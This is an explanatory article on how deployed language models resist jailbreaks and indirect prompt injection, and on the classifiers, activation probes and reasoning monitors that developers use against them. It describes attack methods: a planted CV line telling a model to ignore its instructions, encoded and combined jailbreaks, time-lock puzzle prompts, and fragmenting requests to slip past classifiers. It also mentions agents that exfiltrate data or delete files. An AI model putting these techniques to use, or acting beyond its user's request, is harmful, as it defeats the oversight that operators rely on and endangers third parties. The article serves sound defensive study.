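# Resilience of deployed AI models to jailbreaks and other adversarial attacks

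## What it means for a deployed model to resist attack

An adversarial attack on an AI model is an attempt to make it misbehave with input designed for that purpose. Two kinds matter most for chatbots and other products built on large language models. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model does something its safeguards exist to prevent, such as writing ransomware. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file to make a model that reads them act against the person it is working for. A deployed model is resilient when such attacks rarely succeed, each success takes the attacker a lot of effort, and the operator quickly notices and blocks the attacker.

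### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a programmer uses a coding assistant built on Claude Fable 5, a model that the American company Anthropic released in June 2026, and asks it to look for security flaws in the code of a login page. The account that the request comes from determines which rules apply. The firm that built the assistant has put its own standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the programmer's request. A program around the model sends it both, along with a list of tools it may use, such as reading a file or running a command. In the loop that Rescorla (2026) describes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the model replies with a structured request for a tool, the program runs the tool and returns the result, and this repeats, without any notice to the user, until the model has enough information to answer. A model that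 works through many steps like this with little supervision is called an agent.

Training has taught the model to decline harmful requests. Separate classifiers (smaller automated systems) check the request and the output for signs of misuse and can block the response. Anthropic explained at launch that when a request to Fable 5 trips the cybersecurity classifier, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. This could easily happen to the programmer with the login page. Anthropic has set the classifiers to block a large fraction of low-risk security work as a margin of safety, so they also block some legitimate requests, which are called false positives. Whatever the outcome, Anthropic keeps the exchange for 30 days, partly so that its staff can look for attacks spread over many requests.

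The term "safeguards" covers the model's training, the classifiers, the monitoring, the account rules and the limits on access. An attacker has to deal with all of these together. Even if the attacker persuades the model to comply, a classifier can still block the answer. If the attacker gets past the classifier once, a ban soon afterwards can limit how much they gain from it.

The same model can also be well protected in one product and barely protected in another. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted for a small group of vetted organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also describes those as two configurations of one model. Any figure for how well a model resists attack therefore applies to one configuration of it.

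### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and their neighbours

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker controls. The attacker may want to stop other people from using a system, make it work incorrectly, or extract private information. With generative models, the attacker may also want to get around the owner's restrictions on the system's use, which the taxonomy calls misuse enablement.

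A jailbreak serves that fourth aim. The attacker is a user of the system and needs only the ability to send it messages, which the taxonomy calls query access. Jailbreaks differ widely in how much they unblock, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes two types. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific behaviours. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks most prohibited requests in a domain, such as cyberattack. A real intrusion has many stages, from finding a way in to moving through the network and stealing data, so an attacker with a narrow jailbreak may need a new one at each stage.

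In a prompt injection attack, the attacker controls a resource that the model will read later, and may never touch the AI system itself. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line of text in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. The victim is the user, in this case the recruiter. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection" for cases where users type instructions that override an application's system prompt. Here, "prompt injection" refers only to the indirect kind.

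Two related threats, data poisoning and theft of model weights, fall outside this subject. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with a model's training data before anyone deploys it. A poisoner can plant a phrase that later works as a universal jailbreak, but the defence lies in how developers collect and verify training data. In weight theft, the attacker breaks into the developer's computers and copies the model's numerical parameters. Rescorla classes this as the ordinary risk of keeping anything confidential on a machine connected to the internet. A thief who has the weights can run the model without its classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing, so the hosted service's protections no longer apply. A competitor can also copy a model's abilities more slowly through distillation, by sending it huge numbers of queries and training another model on the replies. Fable 5 has classifiers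 against distillation too, but the distiller wants the model's general competence, and the individual answers may be harmless.

The study of such attacks is older than chatbots. By 2004 researchers had noticed that spammers could defeat machine-learned filters by adding innocent words to their messages. From 2014 Christian Szegedy and others showed that small, calculated changes to a picture made deep neural networks misidentify it. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples, and later ones made image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Language models can be attacked with plain text. In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble reported to OpenAI that user input could override a developer's instructions, and that September the programmer Simon Willison popularised the name "prompt injection". People wrote many early jailbreaks by hand, for instance by asking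 the model to play a character without scruples. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published an automated search for strings of text that push a model towards agreeing to almost any request. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, these strings carry over from one model to another. An attacker can therefore develop them on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and use them against a closed one.

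### Resilience is relative to four things

In the NIST taxonomy, robustness is a system's ability to withstand attacks. Vassilev and colleagues borrow the word "resilience" from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and measure it, like security and robustness, by risk, meaning how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. Robustness can be defined more narrowly as whether the system refuses an attack when it arrives, while resilience also covers the effort and resources the attacker needed beforehand and what the defender does afterwards. Calling a deployed model resilient means little without specifying what the developer prohibits, what access and resources the attacker has, and how fast the defender detects and repairs failures.

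Whether an attack on a model has succeeded depends on what its developer prohibits. Anthropic does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, and publishes these prompts itself. A firm that regards its prompt as a trade secret would count the same disclosure as a successful attack. Finding software flaws is a harder case because it is dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. Anthropic wants Fable 5 blocked from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, and is much less worried about flaws those models can find. Disputes about whether a jailbreak has occurred often start with such cases. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch and the company replied that it was not a real one. Outsiders can hardly judge such a dispute without a public list of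 what the safeguards should stop. Anthropic has since published one with examples, ranging from prohibited uses through two grades of dual use to benign uses.

Users have different levels of access to a deployed model. Some can only type into a chat window, while others use a programming interface that gives them finer control over how the model generates text. Some developers also let customers train a hosted model further on their own examples, which Vassilev and colleagues list as a way to remove its refusals. A system that resists attacks from people with free accounts might therefore still be vulnerable to a paying customer who can train it. Prompt injection depends instead on which emails, pages and files the attacker can get the model to read.

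An attacker's resources include skill and patience as well as money. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking its cybersecurity classifiers, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one during a brief initial test. These results are compatible because the first is evidence only about roughly a thousand hours of work by the people who took part, not about ten thousand hours or a different team. Vassilev and colleagues warn more generally that evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, resources or luck could find.

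The usual test score, the attack success rate, is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful result. It does not measure how quickly an operator detects an attack. In a hypothetical example, two systems each let through one attempt in a hundred, and attempts are independent. The first system's operator closes an account after ten suspicious attempts. An attacker's chance of success per account is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10 per cent, so one success takes ten or eleven accounts on average. The second system's operator never closes accounts, so an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a chance of at least one success of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is above 99 per cent. The first system is far more resilient despite having the same attack success rate, particularly if opening an account requires a payment card or proof of identity.

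### Why the stated goal is cost

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and it wants the remaining ones to be "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a plan to keep most jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very expensive to produce, and monitor closely enough to shut down whatever gets through. David C similarly advises people who build products on top of models to reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, and to be wary of anyone selling a product that claims to stop it.

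Defenders aim to make attacks harder mainly because complete immunity looks unattainable with present methods. This aim would be sensible even if immunity were attainable, because attackers have limited resources and other options. Vassilev and colleagues write that testing that closes off the easy routes can raise the effort an attack requires above what would-be attackers are able or willing to put in. Rescorla argues that well-funded attackers who cannot misuse a hosted model will turn to open-weight models, supply their own computers, and accept results slightly behind the best. If so, the value of a jailbreak to them is its capability gain, which is whatever it lets them do beyond the tools they already have. Once a jailbreak takes more money and effort than that gain is worth, a rational attacker goes elsewhere, and further protection of the hosted model does little to reduce the total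 harm.

A fair objection is that this goal suits developers rather well, because a company that promises only to make attacks difficult can describe almost any single breach as consistent with its promise. The promise is meaningful only when the company says how difficult attacks should be, and for which attackers, and lets someone else check.

### A cybersecurity problem twice over

Resistance to these attacks counts as a cybersecurity goal for two reasons. The first is that the model is an asset attackers can subvert, like a mail server or a database. An agent may have access to its user's files, inbox and passwords, and whoever controls the agent can use them. Rescorla gives the example of an assistant that summarises a malicious email, which causes it to send the user's other emails to the attacker.

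The other reason is that attackers can use the model against other systems. At the end of June 2026 Anthropic rated Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human specialists. Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards. A jailbreak of such a model could harm a hospital or a power company that has never used it. Customers have a reason to demand protection against prompt injection, but with jailbreaks the customer may be the attacker, and the people who need protection are not customers.

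Companies now handle jailbreaks much like flaws in ordinary software, which outsiders report for rewards and developers patch. Anthropic accepts reports on Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform many companies use for this purpose. In one documented case, researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards, and it identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic then suspended the model for everyone. By June 30 the company had trained a new classifier that, by its own count, blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

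Software flaws can usually be fixed more thoroughly than a language model's vulnerability to attack. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. David C writes that this problem peaked around 2010 and became rare after programmers adopted a way of writing queries that prevents the database from interpreting user input as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, because they process both instructions and data as text from which to predict the next piece of text. David C thinks it quite likely that prompt injection will never be fixed this way.

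Jailbreaks have a somewhat different cause, since the user is entitled to give instructions. The model has the harmful ability, that ability closely resembles ones that legitimate users need, and requests can take any form that language allows. A new classifier covers some of those requests but doesn't remove the ability. The "over 99 per cent" figure reflects this. A programmer who fixes an SQL injection can rerun the attack and see it fail every time, but a model may respond differently to the same prompt each time, so the developer can only report a rate. That rate is for the technique in the Amazon report, and a sufficiently different wording might succeed more often. Anthropic concedes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and that some jailbreaks may exploit something so fundamental to the model that a fix would take a long time.

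The developer of a hosted model can protect every user at once by switching on a new classifier. Ordinary software patches protect only the customers who install them, and many take months to do so. Developers of open-weight models cannot protect every user this way, because they cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

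## Why jailbreaks keep being found

The developer of a hosted model can block a known jailbreak for every user at once, but people keep finding new ones. The usual explanation is that safety training has two built-in weaknesses. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed this explanation in *Jailbroken*, after attacking OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

### Two weaknesses in safety training

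Developers first train a chatbot to predict text, using an enormous collection of writing, and then to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. These aims can conflict, a weakness that Wei and colleagues call *competing objectives*. An attacker can word a prompt so that a refusal would break a harmless-looking instruction or be a very improbable continuation of the text. In one attack the researchers tested, the prompt set rules for the form of the answer that left little room for a refusal, and GPT-4 complied with 25 per cent of 32 harmful requests. When they inverted the rules, GPT-4 complied with none, which suggests that the rules caused the failures.

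They call the other weakness *mismatched generalisation*. Safety training uses far less varied text than the earlier training, so a model can understand kinds of input that its safety training didn't cover. GPT-4 answered 34 per cent of the harmful requests when they were written in a common text encoding, against 3 per cent in plain English. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo was less vulnerable to this attack, answering only 3 per cent of the encoded requests, mostly because it couldn't make sense of them.

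Combinations of simple techniques worked best. One combination succeeded on 94 per cent of the requests with GPT-4, although none of its component techniques succeeded on more than half when used alone. An attacker who could choose whichever of 28 attacks worked for each request would have succeeded every time against both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, and it even refused a harmless request in that format. This training did not give it the same protection against other techniques.

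These models are long obsolete and the near-perfect success rates date from 2023, but the explanation has held up better. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) still cites both weaknesses and describes a large literature of attacks on each. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually, and reports evidence supporting it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares expert-chosen combinations of known techniques with random combinations of the same techniques. The expert-chosen combinations succeeded more often, but both approaches exposed the same weak points in the two susceptible models, Grok and Gemini.

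In their 2023 study, Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, researchers now distinguish getting past a model's safeguards from getting useful help. Earlier tests found that some jailbreaks reduced the model's ability by close to zero, while some that use another model to rephrase the request reduced it by over 90 per cent.

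It is less clear what happens inside the model. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' models or training data, so their evidence was indirect, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two weaknesses a "prominent hypothesis". *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) found almost no correlation between an attack's success and the suppression of the model's internal safety features. Success correlated more strongly, at 0.46, with changes in the route that information took through the network, but this accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in success.

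Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem. The conflict between objectives comes from what developers train for, since even safety training penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. A larger model also understands more kinds of input, and safety training has to cover them all. They concluded that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter cannot flag a harmful request written in an encoding it is unable to decode.

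### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Even a small chance of success adds up over repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 63 per cent. At the same p, the attacker needs about 700 attempts for an even chance and about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. If the developer cuts p to 0.0001, the attacker needs ten times as many. That increase is a serious obstacle if attempts cost money, but a minor one if they are free and can be scripted.

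An attacker may succeed by repeating the same request, because models usually choose their words partly at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that one refusal does not rule out a harmful answer to the same request later. It leaves open whether all the extra successes from repetition are real, since an automated judge may have wrongly counted some incoherent answers as successes.

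Real attempts are not independent in the way the formula requires, partly because some requests are much harder to unblock than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated attacks on several leading models with 159 harmful requests. The formula described each request well, but the average success rate over all requests usually rose much more slowly, because a few requests had a tiny chance of success. Suppose that half of all requests have p = 0.01 and the other half have p = 0.00001. The average p is about 0.005, for which the formula gives a 99 per cent success rate after 1,000 attempts. The true figure is about 50 per cent, because nearly all the easy requests have succeeded by then but hardly any of the hard ones have.

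Attempts that use the same wording share its weaknesses. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, therefore counts the altered versions of a request separately from the answers to each version. Suppose one version in ten works with probability 0.01 and the rest never work, so the average is again 0.001. An attacker who tries 1,000 different versions once each has the 63 per cent chance from the formula. An attacker who tries one version 1,000 times has a chance of about 10 per cent, because that version probably never works. If neither the wording nor the system's response varies, all the attempts amount to a single one, as *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out.

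This affects how far a developer can trust a short test. Earlier researchers fitted a fixed power law to the results of repeated attacks and extrapolated it to larger numbers of attempts. In Biroli's experiments on five small open-weight models, the share of requests not yet jailbroken fell faster than such a law predicts as attempts increased. A developer who relied on the fixed curve would therefore underestimate how often a persistent attacker succeeds. Biroli's model does not cover adaptive attacks, in which p can rise as the attacker learns from each response. The developer may also be patching the system in the meantime, which lowers p.

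Account bans limit n. If the developer bans accounts after ten suspicious attempts, as in the earlier example, an attacker with p = 0.001 uses up about 100 accounts per success. If an identity check makes each new account take two hours to create, each success takes about 200 hours of work. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that developers measure the effect of bans as time added for the attacker. Testers keep their accounts during the main exercise, but the developer adds time to their score whenever the system would have banned them. A separate team finds out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks.

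Operators can ban users only for the attempts they notice, and an attacker can practise unobserved on an open-weight model. Still, searching a hosted system for a jailbreak is usually easy to notice. The UK AI Security Institute describes an automated search that is hard to stop in any single exchange but triggers many flags as it runs, and recommends monitoring across batches of exchanges.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

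Some theorists have asked whether a filter could bring p to zero for every attack, and have proved that under certain assumptions it cannot.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider filters that judge text by its meaning, for example by whether a program is malicious. They apply Rice's theorem, which establishes that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. No filter can therefore correctly classify every program as malicious or not. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it "does not technically apply" to real ones. It also rules out only a filter that is right about every possible program. A filter could still be right about nearly every program that people actually write, and refuse the ones it cannot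 classify.

Their other theorem does cover answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as a cipher, to its answer. The filter checks only the answer and has no information about which transformations the user can undo. Any harmless-looking answer could then be a transformed harmful one, so a filter that must block every harmful answer has to block all answers. The theorem doesn't apply to a filter that also checks the prompt, though an attacker could still split a harmful task into harmless parts. Glukhov and colleagues did not consider filters that monitor the model's internal activity.

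Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start from the constraint that a prompt filter should use much less computation than the model it guards, since otherwise the developer could use the filter in place of the model. Their proof exploits this gap with a time-lock puzzle, which seals a message quickly but takes a set amount of computation to open, and running machines in parallel doesn't speed this up. The attacker seals a harmful request in such a puzzle and disguises it as an innocent prompt. The model has enough computing time to open the puzzle, but the filter does not and cannot detect that the prompt contains one.

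The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter cannot access the model's internals, and that the filter must let through a wide variety of innocent prompts. Ball and colleagues show only that there exists a model that no such filter can protect. The one they construct looks for puzzles in its prompts, solves them and follows the instructions inside, behaviour they admit may be "contrived". The gap between filter and model does exist in practice, however, and *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) applies the idea to filters in commercial use.

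Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on answers, including filters with more computing time than the model. Their result applies only when no efficient filter can recognise the harm itself. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harmful answers are easy to tell from harmless ones. They conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety, but this does not rule out classifiers that read the model's internal activity.

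Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, makes the broadest claim. His *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent, finite set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026, and in June NIST presented it as proof that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every adaptive attacker.

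The proof treats guardrails as a checker that verifies proofs of statements. One such statement is that no program of n bits or fewer can output a certain blocked prompt, x. There are infinitely many blocked prompts and only finitely many programs that short, so the statement is true of some x. But when n is large, the checker can never verify it for any x. If it could, a program that short could search through all possible proofs, stop at the first valid one and print its x, which contradicts the statement.

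This unprovable truth concerns the length of the shortest program that can produce a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and the guardrails already block the prompt in question. The proof therefore does not establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. For example, the theorem also applies to a system that refuses every prompt, which nobody can jailbreak. Ball and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the filter to accept innocent prompts. Vassilev's conclusion may well still be true of useful systems. His article's better argument for it is that language is ambiguous and people have practically unlimited ways to hide their intent from a finite set of rules.

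### From theorems to costs

Even if all these conclusions hold for real systems, they rule out only a guarantee. An attacker needs about a thousand attempts per success against a system with p = 0.001 and about a billion against one with p = 0.000000001, though neither system offers a guarantee. The theorems don't show which of the two a given product resembles. Ball and colleagues' attack is easy to carry out, but only against the model they built for the purpose. Vassilev's proof gives attackers no method for finding a working prompt, and Vassilev adds that each new rule against a known working prompt makes the attackers' task harder.

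Security engineers have always worked without such guarantees. Companies use malware scanners even though these face the same undecidability as Glukhov and colleagues' filters. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with controls on what untrusted users and inputs can reach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* gives the example of unemployment insurance. To defraud it on a large scale, a criminal has to buy false identities, forge pay stubs and stay ahead of fraud detectors, which may cost more than the fraud brings in. Vassilev similarly told NIST that developers should aim to make attacks too expensive, through constant red teaming, regular updates and quick recovery.

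Whether developers can make jailbreaking hard is disputed. Rescorla does not expect it to become hard in the near future, "if ever", given how quickly researchers find new techniques. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a speaker from the UK AI Security Institute's team said that defenders are still a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries. The speaker also expected attacks to become more complex. If they do, they will require more effort from attackers.

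The comparison with fraud is imperfect, because a fraudster pays for every false identity, whereas someone who finds a universal jailbreak can publish it for others to use almost for free. Making jailbreaks expensive to find protects a system only until someone publishes one, so the speed of repair matters too. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' plan pays rewards for reported jailbreaks and buys them on black markets once the price falls to what a novice attacker might spend. It retrains its models and classifiers on these jailbreaks every 24 hours.

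## How deployed systems block misuse

Developers expect some attacks to get past any single safeguard, so they use several, an approach Anthropic calls defence in depth. Some safeguards act while the model is answering, and others only after the conversation has ended.

### Safety training

The model receives the whole conversation, including the system prompt and any tool results, and then answers, refuses, or gives a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous part. Developers at first taught models to do this mostly through examples of good and bad answers. OpenAI now also trains its models to write a long chain of thought before answering. In a method it calls deliberative alignment, the model learns the text of the safety policy and practises working out how it applies to a request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the Sol, Terra and Luna models released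 that July, such reasoning helps models resist attempts to get around the rules. It should help most with a disguised request that is unlike the training examples but clearly breaks the policy once the model understands it. It helps less when the attacker has split a harmful task into parts that the policy allows.

Developers also train models to rank instructions by their source. In OpenAI's ranking, the company's rules come first, then those of the firm that built the application, then the user's. A web page or file that the model reads should have no authority. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.99 per cent of attempts to break this ranking in the company's tests. However, the ranking offers little protection when the attacker writes the higher-ranked instructions. A customer who uses the programming interface writes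 the system prompt and can also invent earlier turns of the conversation. *AI Security Leaderboard* lists both among the places where attackers put parts of a jailbreak, along with tool results, which models sometimes treat as more trustworthy than the user's messages.

Astra's safety training, one of OpenAI's main changes after GPT-5.6, included attacks generated by other models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because the prompts came from attackers that OpenAI had instructed to break its earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style. The improvement came with a small drop in the share of benign biology requests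 answered in one test, from 98.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.8 per cent for Astra.

### Turning written rules into a classifier

A classifier scores how likely a text is to be harmful. The operator picks a threshold and blocks anything that scores above it. To train the classifier, a developer needs a large number of examples of harmful and harmless conversations, including kinds of misuse that nobody has attempted yet.

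Anthropic's researchers generate training examples for their classifiers from a list of written rules, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Some rules describe prohibited content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and others describe permitted content on similar subjects, such as the properties of household chemicals. The researchers use a model with no refusal training to write requests under each rule, and then both harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and paraphrase the examples and apply known jailbreak techniques, and a model generates further attacks. The researchers add ordinary harmless requests and train the classifiers on the whole collection. When a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and generate new examples.

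The 2025 system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. The answer classifier updated its score with every token (a word or part of a word) and stopped the answer as soon as the score passed the threshold. Users could therefore read an answer while the model was still writing it, but the system could not remove text they had already seen.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype model guarded by a classifier and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get the model to answer ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One participant seemed to have succeeded, but a programming error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the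 answer.

The prototype also refused far too many legitimate requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, against 14 per cent for the model without classifiers. The new version refused an extra 0.38 per cent of real traffic and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. The 3,000 hours often quoted with these results are evidence about the prototype, not this version.

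### Why small error rates matter

An extra 0.38 per cent of refusals is much larger than the share of requests that are malicious. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its classifier catches 99 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others. It blocks 990 malicious requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones, so only about 2 per cent of the blocked requests are malicious. Even if the developer cuts the false positive rate to 0.05 per cent, the classifier blocks about five legitimate requests for every malicious one.

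An operator can reduce the harm from false positives by checking flagged requests more closely before blocking any. If a classifier that uses little compute flags 5 per cent of traffic and a better one examines only that traffic, most mistakes take up some computing time and the user never notices them. The better classifier can use more compute per request because it handles only a small share of them. Anthropic and OpenAI both now use this approach.

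### The 2026 version of Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that attackers got past classifiers that checked prompts and answers separately. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, where the prompt classifier missed them. Others had the model answer in disguised language, which looked innocent to an answer classifier that could not see the prompt. These attacks also made the model less useful. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one such attack and to 32.3 per cent under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers can find versions that reduce the model's performance less.

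They solved this with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt. Because a larger model now had to check every answer, the safeguards used 50 per cent more compute than the old pair of classifiers. The researchers then added a first classifier that needed less compute and passed on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, this first classifier is a *linear probe*, which reads the model's internal activations instead of text.

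A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces thousands of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies every activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A high z indicates harmful content. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open-weight model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

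When training the probe, the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens in a row, because a single odd token can produce a high score. They had labels only for whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may begin innocently. So they gave the most weight to the places where the probe's scores for harm were highest, which kept the training from penalising it for scoring an innocent opening as innocent.

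A probe may also help when a request uses an encoding that a separate filter cannot decode. If the model has decoded the request, its activations may show this even when the text looks meaningless to a smaller classifier. However, Anthropic's probes flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and developers have to train a new probe for each model.

In December 2025 Anthropic tested the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combined the probe's and classifier's scores, weighting them nearly equally. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests for refusal.

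The table compares four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A jailbreak is high-risk here if it got answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks | Testers' queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
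| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement over the old design is in cost, which fell by more than 96 per cent. The evidence that the new design is better at resisting jailbreaks is weaker. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries. At the old design's rate they would have found between three and four, but a result as low as one would occur by chance more than one time in ten. Nobody got all eight questions answered in about 1,700 hours, which is reassuring, although experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two text classifiers. The final design's refusal rate is far below the 0.38 per cent from 2025, but slightly above those of the two designs before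 it.

All these figures concern weapons of mass destruction, which few ordinary users ask about in detail. Hacking questions are much closer to everyday programming. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Fable 5, which Anthropic deliberately set to over-block, triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Fable remains the version with cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026.

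### OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI also monitors activations in GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. If they suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The system then either blocks the answer or lets it continue, so a false alarm only delays the answer briefly. OpenAI uses this safeguard for higher-risk cases and did not include it for Luna, the cheapest of the three models.

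All three models also have a two-step check on the conversation. A fast classifier checks only whether the conversation concerns biological and chemical risks or cybersecurity. If it does, OpenAI's "safety reasoner", a model trained to reason about safety, classifies the answer by type of threat, if any, and blocks it if that type is high-risk. Someone whose cybersecurity request is blocked can retry it on a less capable model.

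Recognising a topic is usually easier than judging whether a request is dangerous, so a small, fast classifier can do the first step. But if an attacker disguises the topic well enough, the conversation never reaches the safety reasoner. Anthropic's probe avoids this problem by looking for harmful content directly, though this is a harder task for a very simple classifier.

OpenAI tested the whole system on examples it had chosen for their difficulty. The system flagged 94.8 per cent of the biology cases and 80.6 per cent of the cybersecurity cases that it should have flagged. The model itself might still have refused some of the cases that the system missed.

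### Monitoring the model's reasoning

With Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought along with its actions and the rest of the conversation. It is mainly meant to catch an agent that goes beyond what the user asked for, for example by sending private data without permission or deleting files. When the monitor detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user can then review what the agent did and decide whether to let it continue.

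The monitor runs while the agent works, without approving each action in advance, so some harm may happen before it intervenes. OpenAI also does not apply it to every way of using Astra. When customers send requests through one API without a lasting record of the conversation, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot link the requests or pause the agent.

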